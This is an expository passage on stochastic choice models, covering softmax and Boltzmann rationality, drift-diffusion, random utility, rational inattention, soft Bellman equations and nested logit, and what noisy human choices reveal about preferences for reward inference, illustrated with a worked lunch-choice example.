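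The high figure for easy questions is surprising because hardly any of Agranov and Ortoleva's students varied their answers to easy questions. But Manghi and colleagues called a question easy if people in a pilot study answered it quickly and mostly agreed, and in one of their easy pairs the two gambles have the same expected value. They found that variation depended on the chances of winning nothing and of winning the top prize, not on differences in expected value. Researchers have now found deliberate variation with different gambles, but they still don't agree about which questions produce it.

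### Noise in thinking and noise in choosing

People also choose inconsistently when a question has a best answer and varying their choice can only make them less accurate. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) investigated where such errors arise. Participants saw a rapid sequence of 2 to 16 cards, each with a tilted pattern, and had to say which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favoured a particular tilt but contained others too, so a single card was weak evidence. The best strategy was to work out how strongly each card supported each deck and add up the evidence.

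A participant could misperceive a card, weigh or add up the evidence incorrectly, or reach the right conclusion and then pick the wrong answer. Errors in picking the answer happen once per sequence, so they should contribute as much variability after 2 cards as after 16, whereas errors in handling the evidence can happen at every card and should build up. Among the 22 participants in the first experiment, variability grew almost in proportion to the number of cards.

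Errors of perception would build up too, so in a second experiment 17 new participants sometimes had to judge only the last card. The smallest tilt they could distinguish was about 2.4 degrees. It would have had to be about 21 degrees for poor eyesight to explain their errors on whole sequences. When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted a model with all three kinds of error, errors in handling the evidence accounted for 89 per cent of the variability in the first experiment and 96 per cent in the second. Errors in picking the answer accounted for only 5.5 and 3.2 per cent.

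*Noise in Cognition*, a review from 2025, points out that such inefficiency need not be random, because people could also be following a fixed but faulty calculation. Drugowitsch and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, in which 18 participants saw every sequence twice without knowing it. Someone following a fixed calculation would give the same answer both times, but the participants often didn't. About two thirds of their shortfall from the best strategy came from random fluctuation.

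Many models of learning and reasoning add randomness only when the agent picks an action. If instead a similar random error enters with each card, the standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of the number of cards, so it is twice as large after 16 cards as after 4. A softmax rule fitted to the total evidence would then need a β half as large for the longer sequence. β would therefore depend on the length of the problem as well as on the person, so an observer could not estimate it from simple choices and apply it to complicated ones.

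When people learn from rewards, someone who picks an option that has paid less so far may be exploring, or she may have a wrong idea of what the options pay. Findling and colleagues concluded in 2019 that noise in learning, rather than exploration, caused most choices of this kind. A 2023 follow-up, *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, estimated the noise in learning separately from the randomness in choosing. People learned more precisely but chose more variably in its condition with volatile payoffs than in the other two. A model with a single β would have merged these opposite changes.

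Errors in learning also last longer than errors in choosing. If Ana wrongly concludes from one bad lunch that the noodle bar has got worse, she may avoid it for a week and buy sandwiches instead. An observer should not count those five sandwiches as five independent choices.

### The drift-diffusion model

Drugowitsch and colleagues decided how many cards their participants saw, but in ordinary life people decide when they have thought enough. The *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes how people might decide when to stop thinking and choose between two options.

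Suppose Ana is choosing between noodles, with a Q-value of 2, and a sandwich, with a Q-value of 1. As she thinks of reasons for each, she keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at 0. Evidence for the noodles raises the total and evidence for the sandwich lowers it. On average, the total moves towards the better option at a speed v, called the drift, which increases with the difference in value between the two options. Random fluctuations of size σ also push it up and down. Ana chooses noodles as soon as the total reaches an upper bound, a, and the sandwich as soon as it reaches −a. A high bound means she is cautious and waits for a lot of evidence.

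Because of the noise, the total sometimes reaches the wrong bound first. To see how often, take any path that ends at a and turn it upside down, which gives a path that ends at −a. The drift makes the original path more likely than its mirror image. The ratio of their probabilities is exp(2av/σ²), and it is the same for every such pair, because it depends only on where the paths end. The odds in favour of noodles are therefore also exp(2av/σ²) to 1, which gives

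P(noodles) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/σ²))

If the drift is k times the difference between the Q-values, this is exactly the softmax rule for two options, with β = 2ak/σ². So the softmax rule can arise from a plausible account of how people think. But β then combines the agent's caution, the noise in her thinking, and how strongly a difference in value affects the evidence.

Let k and σ both be 1, so that the drift is 1. On a busy day Ana has a meeting at half past twelve and sets her bound at 0.5, which makes β equal to 1, and she chooses noodles 73 per cent of the time. On a quiet day she sets it at 1, which makes β equal to 2, and she chooses noodles 88 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that β is always 1 will infer that noodles are better than a sandwich by 1 on busy days and by 2 on quiet ones, although Ana's tastes haven't changed. If her bound had stayed at 0.5 and the variance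 of the noise, σ², had halved, her choices would have changed in exactly the same way. An observer who watched her decide might notice that she takes about three times as long on quiet days, but a record of her lunches doesn't include decision times.

The match with softmax also depends on details of the model. If Ana's total starts halfway to the upper bound, perhaps because she usually has noodles, she will choose them 75 per cent of the time even when the two meals are equally good. An observer who assumes softmax would infer a difference in value that doesn't exist. If the drift varies from day to day, as it does in many versions of the model, her overall choice probability is an average of softmax curves, which need not be a softmax curve.

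The drift-diffusion model treats the noise in each decision as independent, whereas someone who varies their choices on purpose can plan them ahead. Adamo and Coricelli's *Deliberate Stochastic Choice* reports an experiment, modelled on Agranov and Ortoleva's, that recorded how people moved a computer mouse towards their chosen gamble. A path that curves towards the other gamble suggests hesitation. When repetitions of a question were spaced apart, 84 per cent of participants varied their answers, compared with 65 per cent when the repetitions came in a row. When they came in a row, the paths became much straighter after the first choice, as expected if people planned all three answers at the start.

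When the repetitions were spaced out, the paths curved about as much each time, and Adamo and Coricelli also take this as a sign of deliberate balancing. This evidence is weaker, because someone who had forgotten the question and thought it through again would also hesitate about as much as before.

### The shape of the choice curve

Even where people choose the better option more often as the gap in value grows, this supports stochastic models in general, not softmax in particular. Tversky describes a family of models in which the probability of choosing one option over another is an increasing function of the difference between their values, so they all predict fewer reversals for larger differences. A normal distribution, the bell curve, gives Thurstone's model. A logistic distribution gives the psychologist Duncan Luce's model, which for two options is the softmax rule.

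With suitable scales, the probabilities from the normal and logistic curves never differ by more than about 0.01. Tversky's 20 choices per pair leave a standard error of about 0.09 on a probability of 0.8, so telling the two curves apart would take thousands of repetitions. For large differences in value, however, the curves imply different rates of mistakes. If one option is better by three standard deviations of the normal noise, people choose the worse one about 1.3 times in 1,000 on the normal curve and about 6 times in 1,000 on the logistic one. An observer who assumed the normal curve instead of softmax would count such a choice more than four times as heavily against her hypothesis about the person's values.

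## Rules that turn values into choice probabilities

For choices between two options, the softmax rule and a rule based on the normal curve give nearly the same probabilities, so most arguments for softmax are theoretical. Researchers have derived it from a condition on how choices change with the menu, from hidden shocks with a particular distribution, from limits on attention, and from axioms for a well-designed agent. With one important exception, these derivations give the same probabilities for a single choice. However, they imply different values of the randomness to the agent, which affects her behaviour whenever one choice determines her later options.

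### Why the exponential

Luce's 1959 derivation relies on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that the relative probability of two options does not depend on which other options are available. Suppose Ana is 2.72 times as likely to have noodles as a sandwich when she could also skip lunch. That ratio must stay the same when she can't skip lunch. Any rule that meets this condition and gives every option a nonzero probability is equivalent to assigning each option a positive weight and choosing in proportion to the weights. Every positive number is the exponential of some number, so Luce could write each weight as exp(v). But v is then just the logarithm of a weight, and nothing so far connects it to rewards.

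Pitis makes the connection with a stronger condition, under which the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values. Write ψ(d) for the ratio when the difference is d. For any three actions a, b and c,

π(a)/π(b) × π(b)/π(c) = π(a)/π(c)

If a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, then a is better than c by d₁ + d₂, so

ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

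When value differences add, the probability ratios must therefore multiply. If better actions are also more likely, only an exponential function does this, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β, which is the softmax rule. In Ana's case, a difference of 1 makes noodles 2.72 times as likely as a sandwich, and another difference of 1 makes a sandwich 2.72 times as likely as nothing. Noodles are therefore 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39 times as likely as nothing.

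The proof needs at least three actions. With only two, there is no second ratio to multiply the first by, so any increasing curve works, including the cumulative normal curve, as long as swapping the options swaps their probabilities. People who rate chatbots usually compare two answers at a time, so this argument does not justify using the Bradley–Terry model for their choices. It also does not determine β, since doubling every reward and halving β gives the same policy.

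### Hidden shocks and costly attention

Economists usually derive softmax from a random utility model, in which each option's Q-value is added to a hidden random shock and the agent takes the option with the highest total. Daniel McFadden developed this approach for single choices in the 1970s, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. The shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. In the distribution's simplest form, the chance that a shock is below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

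To see why this gives softmax, we can picture a bell that rings at random, once an hour on average. If ε is a Gumbel shock, exp(−ε) has the same distribution as the time in hours until the bell first rings. Adding Q to the shock is like making the bell ring exp(Q) times as often. If each option has its own bell, the option with the highest total is the one whose bell rings first. Ana's three bells ring 7.39, 2.72 and 1 times an hour on average, or 11.11 times in all, so the noodle bell rings first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665, which is its softmax probability.

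John Yellott proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and independent shocks from a single distribution, only Gumbel shocks satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, object that there is no clear economic or psychological reason why shocks should have this distribution. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and defend it mainly as a convenience, because normal shocks give no simple formula for the probabilities. Pitis suggests that an agent that repeatedly picks the best of several noisy estimates might end up with roughly Gumbel errors, because the largest of many noisy numbers tends to follow a Gumbel distribution. Nobody has yet made this argument precise for sequences of decisions.

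Matějka and McKay's own derivation, from the effort of learning about one's options, assumes no particular distribution of shocks. The cost of learning is proportional to the expected reduction in entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the agent needs to ask. She decides what to ask as well as how much. If option i really pays v_i, her best strategy leads her to choose it with probability

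P_i = p_i exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j p_j exp(v_j/λ)

Here λ is the cost of a unit of information, so 1/λ corresponds to β. The weight p_i is the probability that she chooses option i, averaged over all the situations she thinks possible, so it reflects what she expects before she examines today's options. If the options look alike in advance, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to softmax. Otherwise the weight has the same effect as adding λ ln p_i to option i's payoff.

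An observer can easily mistake this weight for value, just as they can mistake a head start for value in the drift-diffusion model. If λ is 1 and Ana's experience gives noodles a weight of 0.75 and a sandwich a weight of 0.25, an observer using the plain softmax rule will infer that noodles are better by ln 3, or about 1.1, even though the two are equally good. The harder it is for her to find out about today's food, the more her choices depend on her expectations.

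*Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) extends the model to repeated decisions. The agent's choices resemble those in the standard sequential softmax model, but are biased towards a default that does not depend on the current state. The two models fit choice data equally well but predict different behaviour when circumstances change. An observer therefore can't infer from a good fit to Ana's lunches how much of her preference for noodles is habit.

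### The soft Bellman equation

If an agent will choose perfectly from the next step on, the value of a state, V(s), is the largest Q(s, a). An agent with hidden shocks can do better than that on average, because a shock sometimes makes another action more attractive. Before the agent sees the shocks, the value of the state is the expected value of the highest sum of Q(s, a) and the action's shock.

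The bells give this value too. Ana's three bells together behave like a single bell that rings 11.11 times an hour, so her highest total has the same distribution as a single shock raised by ln(11.11). If the shocks average zero, its expected value is about 2.41. In general,

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward and the expectation is over the next state s′. Together these lines make up the *soft Bellman equation*. The ordinary Bellman equation has the maximum of the Q-values in place of the first line. With n actions, the soft value is above the maximum by at most ln(n)/β, so the two equations agree when β is very large.

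The first line contains an entropy term, although it is not obvious at first sight. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives V(s) = Q(s, a) − (1/β) ln π(a | s) for every action a. Averaging over the actions gives

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a) + (1/β) H(π)

where H(π) = −Σ_a π(a | s) ln π(a | s) is the entropy of the policy, which is larger the more evenly the agent spreads her choices. The last term is the *entropy bonus*. Softmax is also the policy that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. Machine learning researchers often start from there, adding entropy to the reward and deriving softmax as the optimum.

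The *entropy-regularised policy* is softmax over these soft Q-values. The Boltzmann-rational policy is softmax over ordinary Q-values, so an agent following it chooses randomly now but plans as if she will always choose the best action later. The two policies are the same at Ana's desk, because no later choice affects her lunch. They can differ greatly when an action leads to further choices.

Suppose Ana must first decide where to eat. One restaurant serves a single dish worth 2, and a canteen serves five dishes worth 1 each. With γ = 0.9 and no cost of walking, the ordinary Q-values are 1.8 for the restaurant and 0.9 for the canteen, so with β = 1 the Boltzmann-rational policy chooses the restaurant 71 per cent of the time. The soft value of the canteen is 1 + ln 5, or about 2.61, because five dishes give Ana five chances of a favourable shock. Its soft Q-value is 2.35, so the entropy-regularised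 policy chooses the restaurant only 37 per cent of the time.

In *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) set β to 1 and subtract κ ln n from the value of a menu with n options. When κ is 0, this is the standard model, in which the agent always wants more options. When κ is 1, the canteen is worth no more than one of its dishes, and Ana again chooses the restaurant 71 per cent of the time. Values between 0 and 1 give intermediate cases. The parameter κ does not affect a one-off choice, so an observer can estimate it only by watching people choose between menus.

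The timing of decisions is also informative. An agent with κ at 0 enjoys deciding and wants to do it early, whereas one with κ at 1 or more dislikes deciding and puts it off. Fudenberg and Strzalecki point out that if people typically prefer to postpone decisions, this is a reason to allow positive κ. Most applied work nonetheless sets κ to 0.

### What the entropy bonus stands for

In the econometric interpretation, the entropy bonus is the expected value of rewards that the agent sees but the observer doesn't. Rawat and Rust show that the hidden reward of an action, averaged over the times the agent chooses it, is −(1/β) ln π(a | s). For Ana this is 0.41 when she has noodles, 1.41 when she has a sandwich, and 2.41 when she skips lunch. Adding each option's Q-value (2, 1 and 0, respectively) gives 2.41 in every case. On this interpretation, she does as well on average when she skips lunch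 as when she eats noodles, because she skips lunch only when she has an unusually strong hidden reason to.

Machine learning researchers commonly treat the entropy bonus as something the agent wants for its own sake. This can be a sensible design choice for a program. Haarnoja and colleagues, for example, added entropy to the reward in 2017 so that a program running Q-learning would keep trying every action. It is more doubtful as a description of people, and Rawat and Rust say it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. The students who paid Agranov and Ortoleva for a coin toss evidently did want to randomise. But they did so mostly when the gambles were hard to compare, whereas an entropy bonus would imply randomising whenever two options were close in value.

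Pitis proposes that the bonus is the value of having options. In expected utility theory, a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes, with no bonus added. Pitis applies this principle only to randomness in the environment. Being able to choose can be worth more than a lottery with the same probabilities, because someone who chooses could still do otherwise.

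To determine how much more it is worth, Pitis adds a second condition, that an action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without that action. Ana's menu is worth 2.41. If she couldn't skip lunch, it would be worth ln(10.11), or about 2.31. The loss is 0.094, so the probability that she skips lunch is 1 − exp(−0.094), or 0.09. With three or more actions, Pitis's axioms together yield softmax, the entropy bonus and the soft Bellman equation.

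The second condition is harder to accept than the first. Most people have some idea whether adding a dish should change how they compare two others, but few have any idea whether the probability of choosing a dish should depend only on how much value would be lost by removing it. Pitis acknowledges that the condition is strong, that the result depends heavily on it, and that the axioms assume choice is valuable without explaining why.

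These interpretations differ about how well Ana would do if a machine ordered her lunch. The machine could draw at random from her own probabilities, order exactly what she would have chosen that day, or order noodles every day. The table gives the average value to her in each case, with β = 1 and assuming that if she has a taste for mixing, she doesn't mind who does it.

| Source of the randomness | Ana chooses | Machine draws from her probabilities | Machine orders what she would have chosen | Noodles every day |
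|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Hidden rewards | 2.41 | 1.58 | 2.41 | 2 |
| A taste for mixing | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2 |
| The worth of having options | 2.41 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2 |

Ana's lunch record is the same in all four cases, but an observer could learn more from her reactions to the machines. For example, if she resented even a machine that always guessed her choice correctly, she would probably place some value on choosing.

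### Other choice rules

Besides the ε-greedy rule, three others are common in statistics and machine learning. *Probit* is a random utility model with normal shocks. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent that is unsure of the values draws one value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. If the beliefs are normal, independent and equally uncertain, Thompson sampling is the same as probit. *Sparse* rules replace entropy with another measure of spread, so that actions that are bad enough get a probability of exactly zero.

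The table applies these rules to Ana's Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax has β = 1, ε-greedy has ε = 1/3, and the probit shocks have the same variance as the Gumbel ones. The sparse rule uses 1 minus the sum of squared probabilities in place of entropy. The last two columns show the probability of noodles divided by the probability of a sandwich, first with all three options and then when Ana can't skip lunch.

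| Rule | Noodles | Sandwich | Nothing | Ratio with three options | Ratio with two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| ε-greedy | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 4 | 2 |
| Probit | 0.657 | 0.261 | 0.083 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Sparse | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The ε-greedy rule depends heavily on the menu, and it treats a sandwich and no lunch as equally likely mistakes, which makes it a poor model of a person. For Ana's lunches, probit departs only slightly from independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the choice between softmax and probit hardly matters.

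The sparse rule meets the condition in this table only because the missing option already had probability 0. If the menu also includes a soup worth 1.5, the ratio of noodles to sandwiches rises from 3 to 7. Sparse rules also bring back a problem that stochastic policies were meant to remove, because a skipped lunch would have probability 0 and observing one would rule out the hypothesis.

Under Thompson sampling, the relative odds of choosing two actions can also depend on which other actions are available. In an example by Pitis, action a is worth 2 or 5 and action b is worth 0 or 4, each with equal chances. When only these two are available, the agent chooses a three times as often as b. Adding an action worth exactly 3 lowers the ratio to 2, because the agent now chooses the new action instead of a when a is worth 2 and b is worth 0. Such an agent is not unreasonable, so a rule can break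 Luce's condition without being irrational.

### Red buses, blue buses and paraphrases

The economist Gerard Debreu criticised Luce's condition in 1960 with an example that is now usually told with buses. A commuter who doesn't care about colours takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. When the company adds a blue bus, softmax gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the train's probability falls from a half to a third even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour. It would be more natural for the train to keep its half and for the buses to share the rest.

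If the commuter behaves in the natural way, softmax misrepresents her values. She takes the train twice as often as either bus, so an observer who treats the buses as separate options and sets β = 1 will infer that she values the train more than either bus by ln 2, or about 0.69, even though she likes them equally. In the random utility model, the error comes from giving each bus an independent shock, when whatever makes the red bus attractive on a given morning also makes the blue one attractive.

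Pitis describes a similar case in which a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers, ten of which paraphrase one another. Softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 per cent and the distinct answer about 9 per cent. If the ten paraphrases counted as one option, that option and the distinct answer would each get 50 per cent. Pitis also cites Xu and colleagues (2023), who found that near-duplicates can cause reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry model to rank answers wrongly.

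McFadden's *nested logit* model repairs this by sorting similar options into groups, called nests. The agent chooses a nest and then an option within it, using softmax both times. The value of nest k is

I_k = (1/β_k) ln Σ_a exp(β_k Q(a))

where the sum covers the options in the nest and β_k is the inverse temperature there. The agent chooses between nests by softmax over these values, with an inverse temperature μ that is no larger than β_k. If μ equals β_k in every nest, the model is ordinary softmax. As μ becomes small compared with β_k, duplicates add less and less to the appeal of their nest. With all Q-values equal, the two buses together get a probability of 67 per cent when μ/β_k is 1, 59 per cent when it is 0.5, and close to 50 per cent when it is near 0. For the ten paraphrases, a ratio of 0.1 brings their share down from 91 to about 56 per cent.

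Nested logit requires someone to decide which options belong together. This is easy for buses but much harder for written answers, which can share most of their words and give opposite advice. Pitis knew of no one who had used nested logit in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) also groups choices when inferring goals. It treats a person demonstrating a task as choosing a plan and then carrying it out imperfectly, and it models the execution errors with a softmax rule. A robot using this method learned household tasks from one to three demonstrations. Compared with systems that had no explicit model of rationality, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration and 28 points higher after three. The experiment tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the two-stage model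 contributed.

Models in which attention takes effort can handle duplicate options without nests. Matějka and McKay prove that an agent who knows two options to be identical treats them as one, so adding a blue bus identical to the red one doesn't make the agent less likely to choose the train. In their model, unlike in any random utility model, adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if a rare event has happened and 0 otherwise. Checking whether the event has happened isn't worth the effort, so the agent always takes the 0.5. Now add a third option that brings a large gain or a large loss depending on the same event. Checking is now worth the effort, and the agent will sometimes take the second option, which she never took before.

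### Errors that last

All these rules describe a single choice. To model a sequence, researchers usually apply softmax separately in each state, which assumes that errors or shocks on different occasions are independent. If Ana passes the noodle bar by mistake on Monday, she is no more likely to do so on Tuesday. Rawat and Rust call this another restrictive assumption that researchers make for computational reasons. Some methods allow shocks to persist, but they remain burdensome. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki study a more general model in which the agent's hidden utilities follow a random process over time.

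Laidlaw and Dragan's distribution over whole policies, which they call the *Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, allows errors to persist in a different way. The probability of a policy π is

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the expected discounted total of rewards from following π. The agent draws a policy once and keeps to it. She might draw a policy that is slightly worse than the best, and she will then make the same mistakes every time she is in the same state.

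In Laidlaw and Dragan's example of a walk to work, routes A, B and C have rewards of 4, 5 and 1. After four days on route A, ordinary softmax with β = 1 still gives route B a probability of 72 per cent, while their model gives route A 73 per cent. An observer who doesn't know the rewards and assumes independent errors would soon conclude that the walker prefers A, because four days on A have a probability of only about 0.005 if B is better. But if the walker settled on a route once and has stuck to it, the four days are closer to a single piece of evidence.

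The model also needs a starting distribution over policies, before it accounts for rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan chose one that favours nearly deterministic policies, and it predicted people's behaviour better than one that gave equal weight to every mixture of actions. The resulting distribution covers every possible policy, so they could not calculate it exactly and trained a neural network to approximate it.

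They first tested the model on simulated walkers who carried apples around an obstacle. Some walkers always went round the same way, and others chose a direction at random on each trip. The model predicted both kinds better than ordinary softmax did. Its success with the random walkers is surprising, but those walkers never turned back halfway, whereas softmax allows a change of direction at every step.

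Laidlaw and Dragan compared softmax with their new model, the Boltzmann Policy Distribution, on human players of Overcooked. The comparison makes softmax look worse than it is. Softmax predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing, but most of the moves were "stay" (doing nothing), so a model could score well just by predicting that people would stand still. A version of the new model with no information about rewards seemed to do well for this reason. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" moves, that version did poorly and softmax improved, but the Boltzmann Policy Distribution still did better than softmax.

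Laidlaw and Dragan also trained programs to play alongside a simulated human partner. Those that practised with partners drawn from the new model scored higher in all three kitchens than those that practised with softmax partners. Programs that could remember their partner's earlier moves did about as well as those that couldn't, although the ability to learn from past behaviour is the model's main attraction. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that programs with memory may be harder to train.

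The rewards were known in these experiments. Laidlaw and Dragan expected that a better model of behaviour would also improve inferences about rewards, but they left testing this for later work. Softmax in each state remains the default.

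## What random choices reveal about the strength of preferences

An observer who trusts the softmax rule can run it in reverse. Dividing the probability of action a by the probability of action b cancels the sum at the bottom of the fraction, and taking the logarithm gives

ln [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

Because Ana sometimes chooses a sandwich for lunch, an observer can work out how much she prefers noodles. Her probabilities are 0.665 for noodles, 0.245 for a sandwich and 0.090 for nothing. Both ln(0.665/0.245) and ln(0.245/0.090) come to 1.00, so with β = 1 the observer recovers the gaps of 1 between her Q-values, which are 2, 1 and 0.

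If Ana had noodles every day, the observer could conclude only that she values noodles most. Her choices would fit values of 2, 1 and 0, but also 2, 1.99 and −50, or 2, −50 and 1.99. Mistakes can therefore make an agent easier to understand.

The observer needs β to express the gaps as rewards. Without it, she can still learn the ratio between the gaps, because a sandwich is halfway in value between nothing and noodles whatever β is.

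### How much an optimal policy leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which rewards are compatible with each kind of policy. Their theorems are easiest to follow when rewards depend only on the state and the action. Suppose the true reward is R and the observer knows every optimal action in every state. Another reward R′ fits this knowledge if and only if there is a function Ψ, with one number for each state, such that

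R′(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γ E[Ψ(s′)] − c(s, a)

where c(s, a) is 0 for the optimal actions and any positive number for the others. Ψ is the value function under the new reward, and c is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. An optimal policy shows which actions fall short but puts no limit on how far.

Now suppose the agent chooses by softmax and the observer knows β. The shortfalls are then fixed, and the only rewards that fit are R itself and those that potential shaping produces from it, which leaves one free number per state. This holds for both the Boltzmann-rational and the entropy-regularised policy. For the entropy-regularised one, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a result by Cao and colleagues that works as a recipe:

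R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

For any function v the observer chooses, the formula gives the one reward for which π is the agent's policy and v is its value function.

To compare the sizes of the two sets, suppose an environment has 100 states, with three actions and a single best action in each. A reward function then consists of 300 numbers. A softmax policy leaves 100 of them free and determines the other 200 from those. An optimal policy determines none of them exactly, because the observer can choose any values for the 100 values of Ψ and any positive values for the 200 shortfalls.

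An optimal agent also shows less of its policy than a softmax agent does. It may never enter some states, and the rewards there can vary greatly without changing what the observer sees. If Ana always walks to the noodle bar, for example, nobody finds out what she would order in the canteen. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, so it eventually visits every state it can reach.

The difference matters when the noodle bar is closed, because a machine that has only observed her eating noodles can't infer whether she would rather have a sandwich or nothing.

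### Noisy and noiseless comparisons

An observer can ask a person to compare two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) instead of watching an agent act. Suppose the person chooses by softmax over the trajectories' total discounted rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β and has unlimited comparisons between trajectories of every length can determine the reward of every step that can occur. For example, the person can compare a single step with an empty trajectory, whose total reward is 0. If β is 1 and the person prefers the step 88 per cent of the time, its reward is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

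A person who never errs would always prefer the step with the higher reward, whether that reward was 2 or 200. Noiseless comparisons therefore show only the order of the total rewards. Doubling every reward changes none of the answers, and in some environments neither does any other change that keeps the rewards in order and leaves zero at zero. Noisy comparisons are strictly more informative. Chess ratings also depend on noise, because if the stronger player always won, results would rank the players without showing how far apart they were.

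Knowing only the order of someone's preferences is not enough to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the noodle bar is often full, so that setting out for it gives Ana noodles with probability 0.6 and otherwise no lunch. If noodles, a sandwich and nothing are worth 2, 1 and 0, setting out is worth 1.2, so she should go. If the sandwich is worth 1.5 instead, she should have the sandwich. Someone who compared the three outcomes for her without error would rank them the same way in both cases.

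An observer can also learn the strength of preferences without noise. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares lotteries over trajectories and makes no mistakes. Her answers determine each trajectory's total reward up to a choice of unit and zero point. If Ana is indifferent between a sandwich and a coin toss for noodles or nothing, she must value the sandwich halfway between noodles and nothing, and the observer needs no model of how she makes errors. Even without lotteries, noiseless comparisons of trajectories determine the rewards except for their scale in some environments. Noise then adds only the scale, and the observer gets that from knowing β, which she can't infer from choices alone.

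### When the noise has another form

Skalse and colleagues warn that these results rely heavily on the precise structure of the noise. Suppose Ana follows the ε-greedy rule with ε = 1/3, so that she has noodles two thirds of the time and each of the alternatives one sixth of the time. The log-ratio formula gives a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, between noodles and a sandwich, and a gap of 0 between a sandwich and nothing. It would give the same two numbers if the sandwich were worth 1.99 or −50, because an ε-greedy agent's random choices reveal nothing about the strength of its preferences. An observer might become suspicious after finding the same ratio of 4 to 1 in every situation, but would have no reason to after seeing only Ana's lunches.

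Other mistakes about the noise do less harm. If Ana's choices follow the probit rule, the softmax formula gives gaps of 0.92 and 1.15 where the true gaps are 1 and 1. The error is larger for large gaps, and if two options differed by 10, the formula would give almost 18.

An observer can draw some conclusions about the strength of preferences without knowing the exact form of the choice rule. It is enough to assume that the probability of choosing one option over another rises with the gap in their values, along the same curve for every pair. Economists call models with this assumption *Fechnerian*, after the 19th-century psychologist Gustav Fechner. If Ana picks noodles over a sandwich as often as she picks a sandwich over nothing, the two gaps must be equal, whatever the curve's shape. The observer needs to know the shape only to turn unequal frequencies into numerical values for the gaps.

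Even this weaker assumption can fail for people. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, the students varied their answers mainly when they faced a trade-off, so an observer who applied a single curve to the average payoffs would conclude that half a token matters more than seven tokens.

### How many choices it takes

The theorems also assume unlimited data, and strong preferences take a lot of data to measure. If two options differ by 10 and β is 1, the agent picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices, since exp(10) is about 22,026. At one lunch a day, that is once in 60 years. Suppose Ana chooses only between noodles and a sandwich, and has noodles 100 days in a row. With β = 1, an observer can be 95 per cent confident that the gap is at least 3.5, but can't put any upper limit on it.

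One might hope that a less predictable agent would always be more informative, but this is not so. When β is close to 0, the agent picks each option about half the time whatever their values, and a small sampling error in the frequencies becomes a large error in the gap once the observer divides by β. If p is the probability of the better option, the standard error of the estimated gap after n choices is roughly

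1 / (β √(n p (1 − p)))

This is large at low β because of the factor β, and at high β because of the factor 1 − p. The table shows how many choices an observer who knows β needs to estimate a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1.

| β | How often the agent picks the worse option | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | about 40,000 |
| 1 | 26.9% | about 510 |
| 2.4 | 8.3% | about 230 |
| 5 | 0.67% | about 600 |
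| 10 | 0.0045% | about 22,000 |

We learn most about this gap from an agent that errs about one time in twelve. For a gap of 10, the best β would be 0.24, so no single β suits a menu with both small and large differences.

Two recent analyses extend such calculations to sequences of decisions. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent whose situation consists of d continuous variables, such as a car's position and speed. They estimate the policy from one long record, take logarithms as in the recipe above, and select the compatible reward with the smallest average square. If the Q-values vary smoothly with the situation, the squared error after N steps is of the order of

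(A / (β² N))^(2k / (2k + d))

where A is the number of actions and k measures smoothness, roughly as the number of derivatives. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. With k = 1, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data when d is 1, and 64 times as much when d is 10.

This formula seems to imply that a larger β always helps, contrary to the table. They differ partly because Belomestny and colleagues weight the error for each action by how often the expert takes it, so a huge error about an action that comes up once in 22,000 steps hardly counts. That is sensible for reproducing the expert's behaviour, but not for learning how strongly she dislikes the things she avoids. The rate also holds only once N is large enough.

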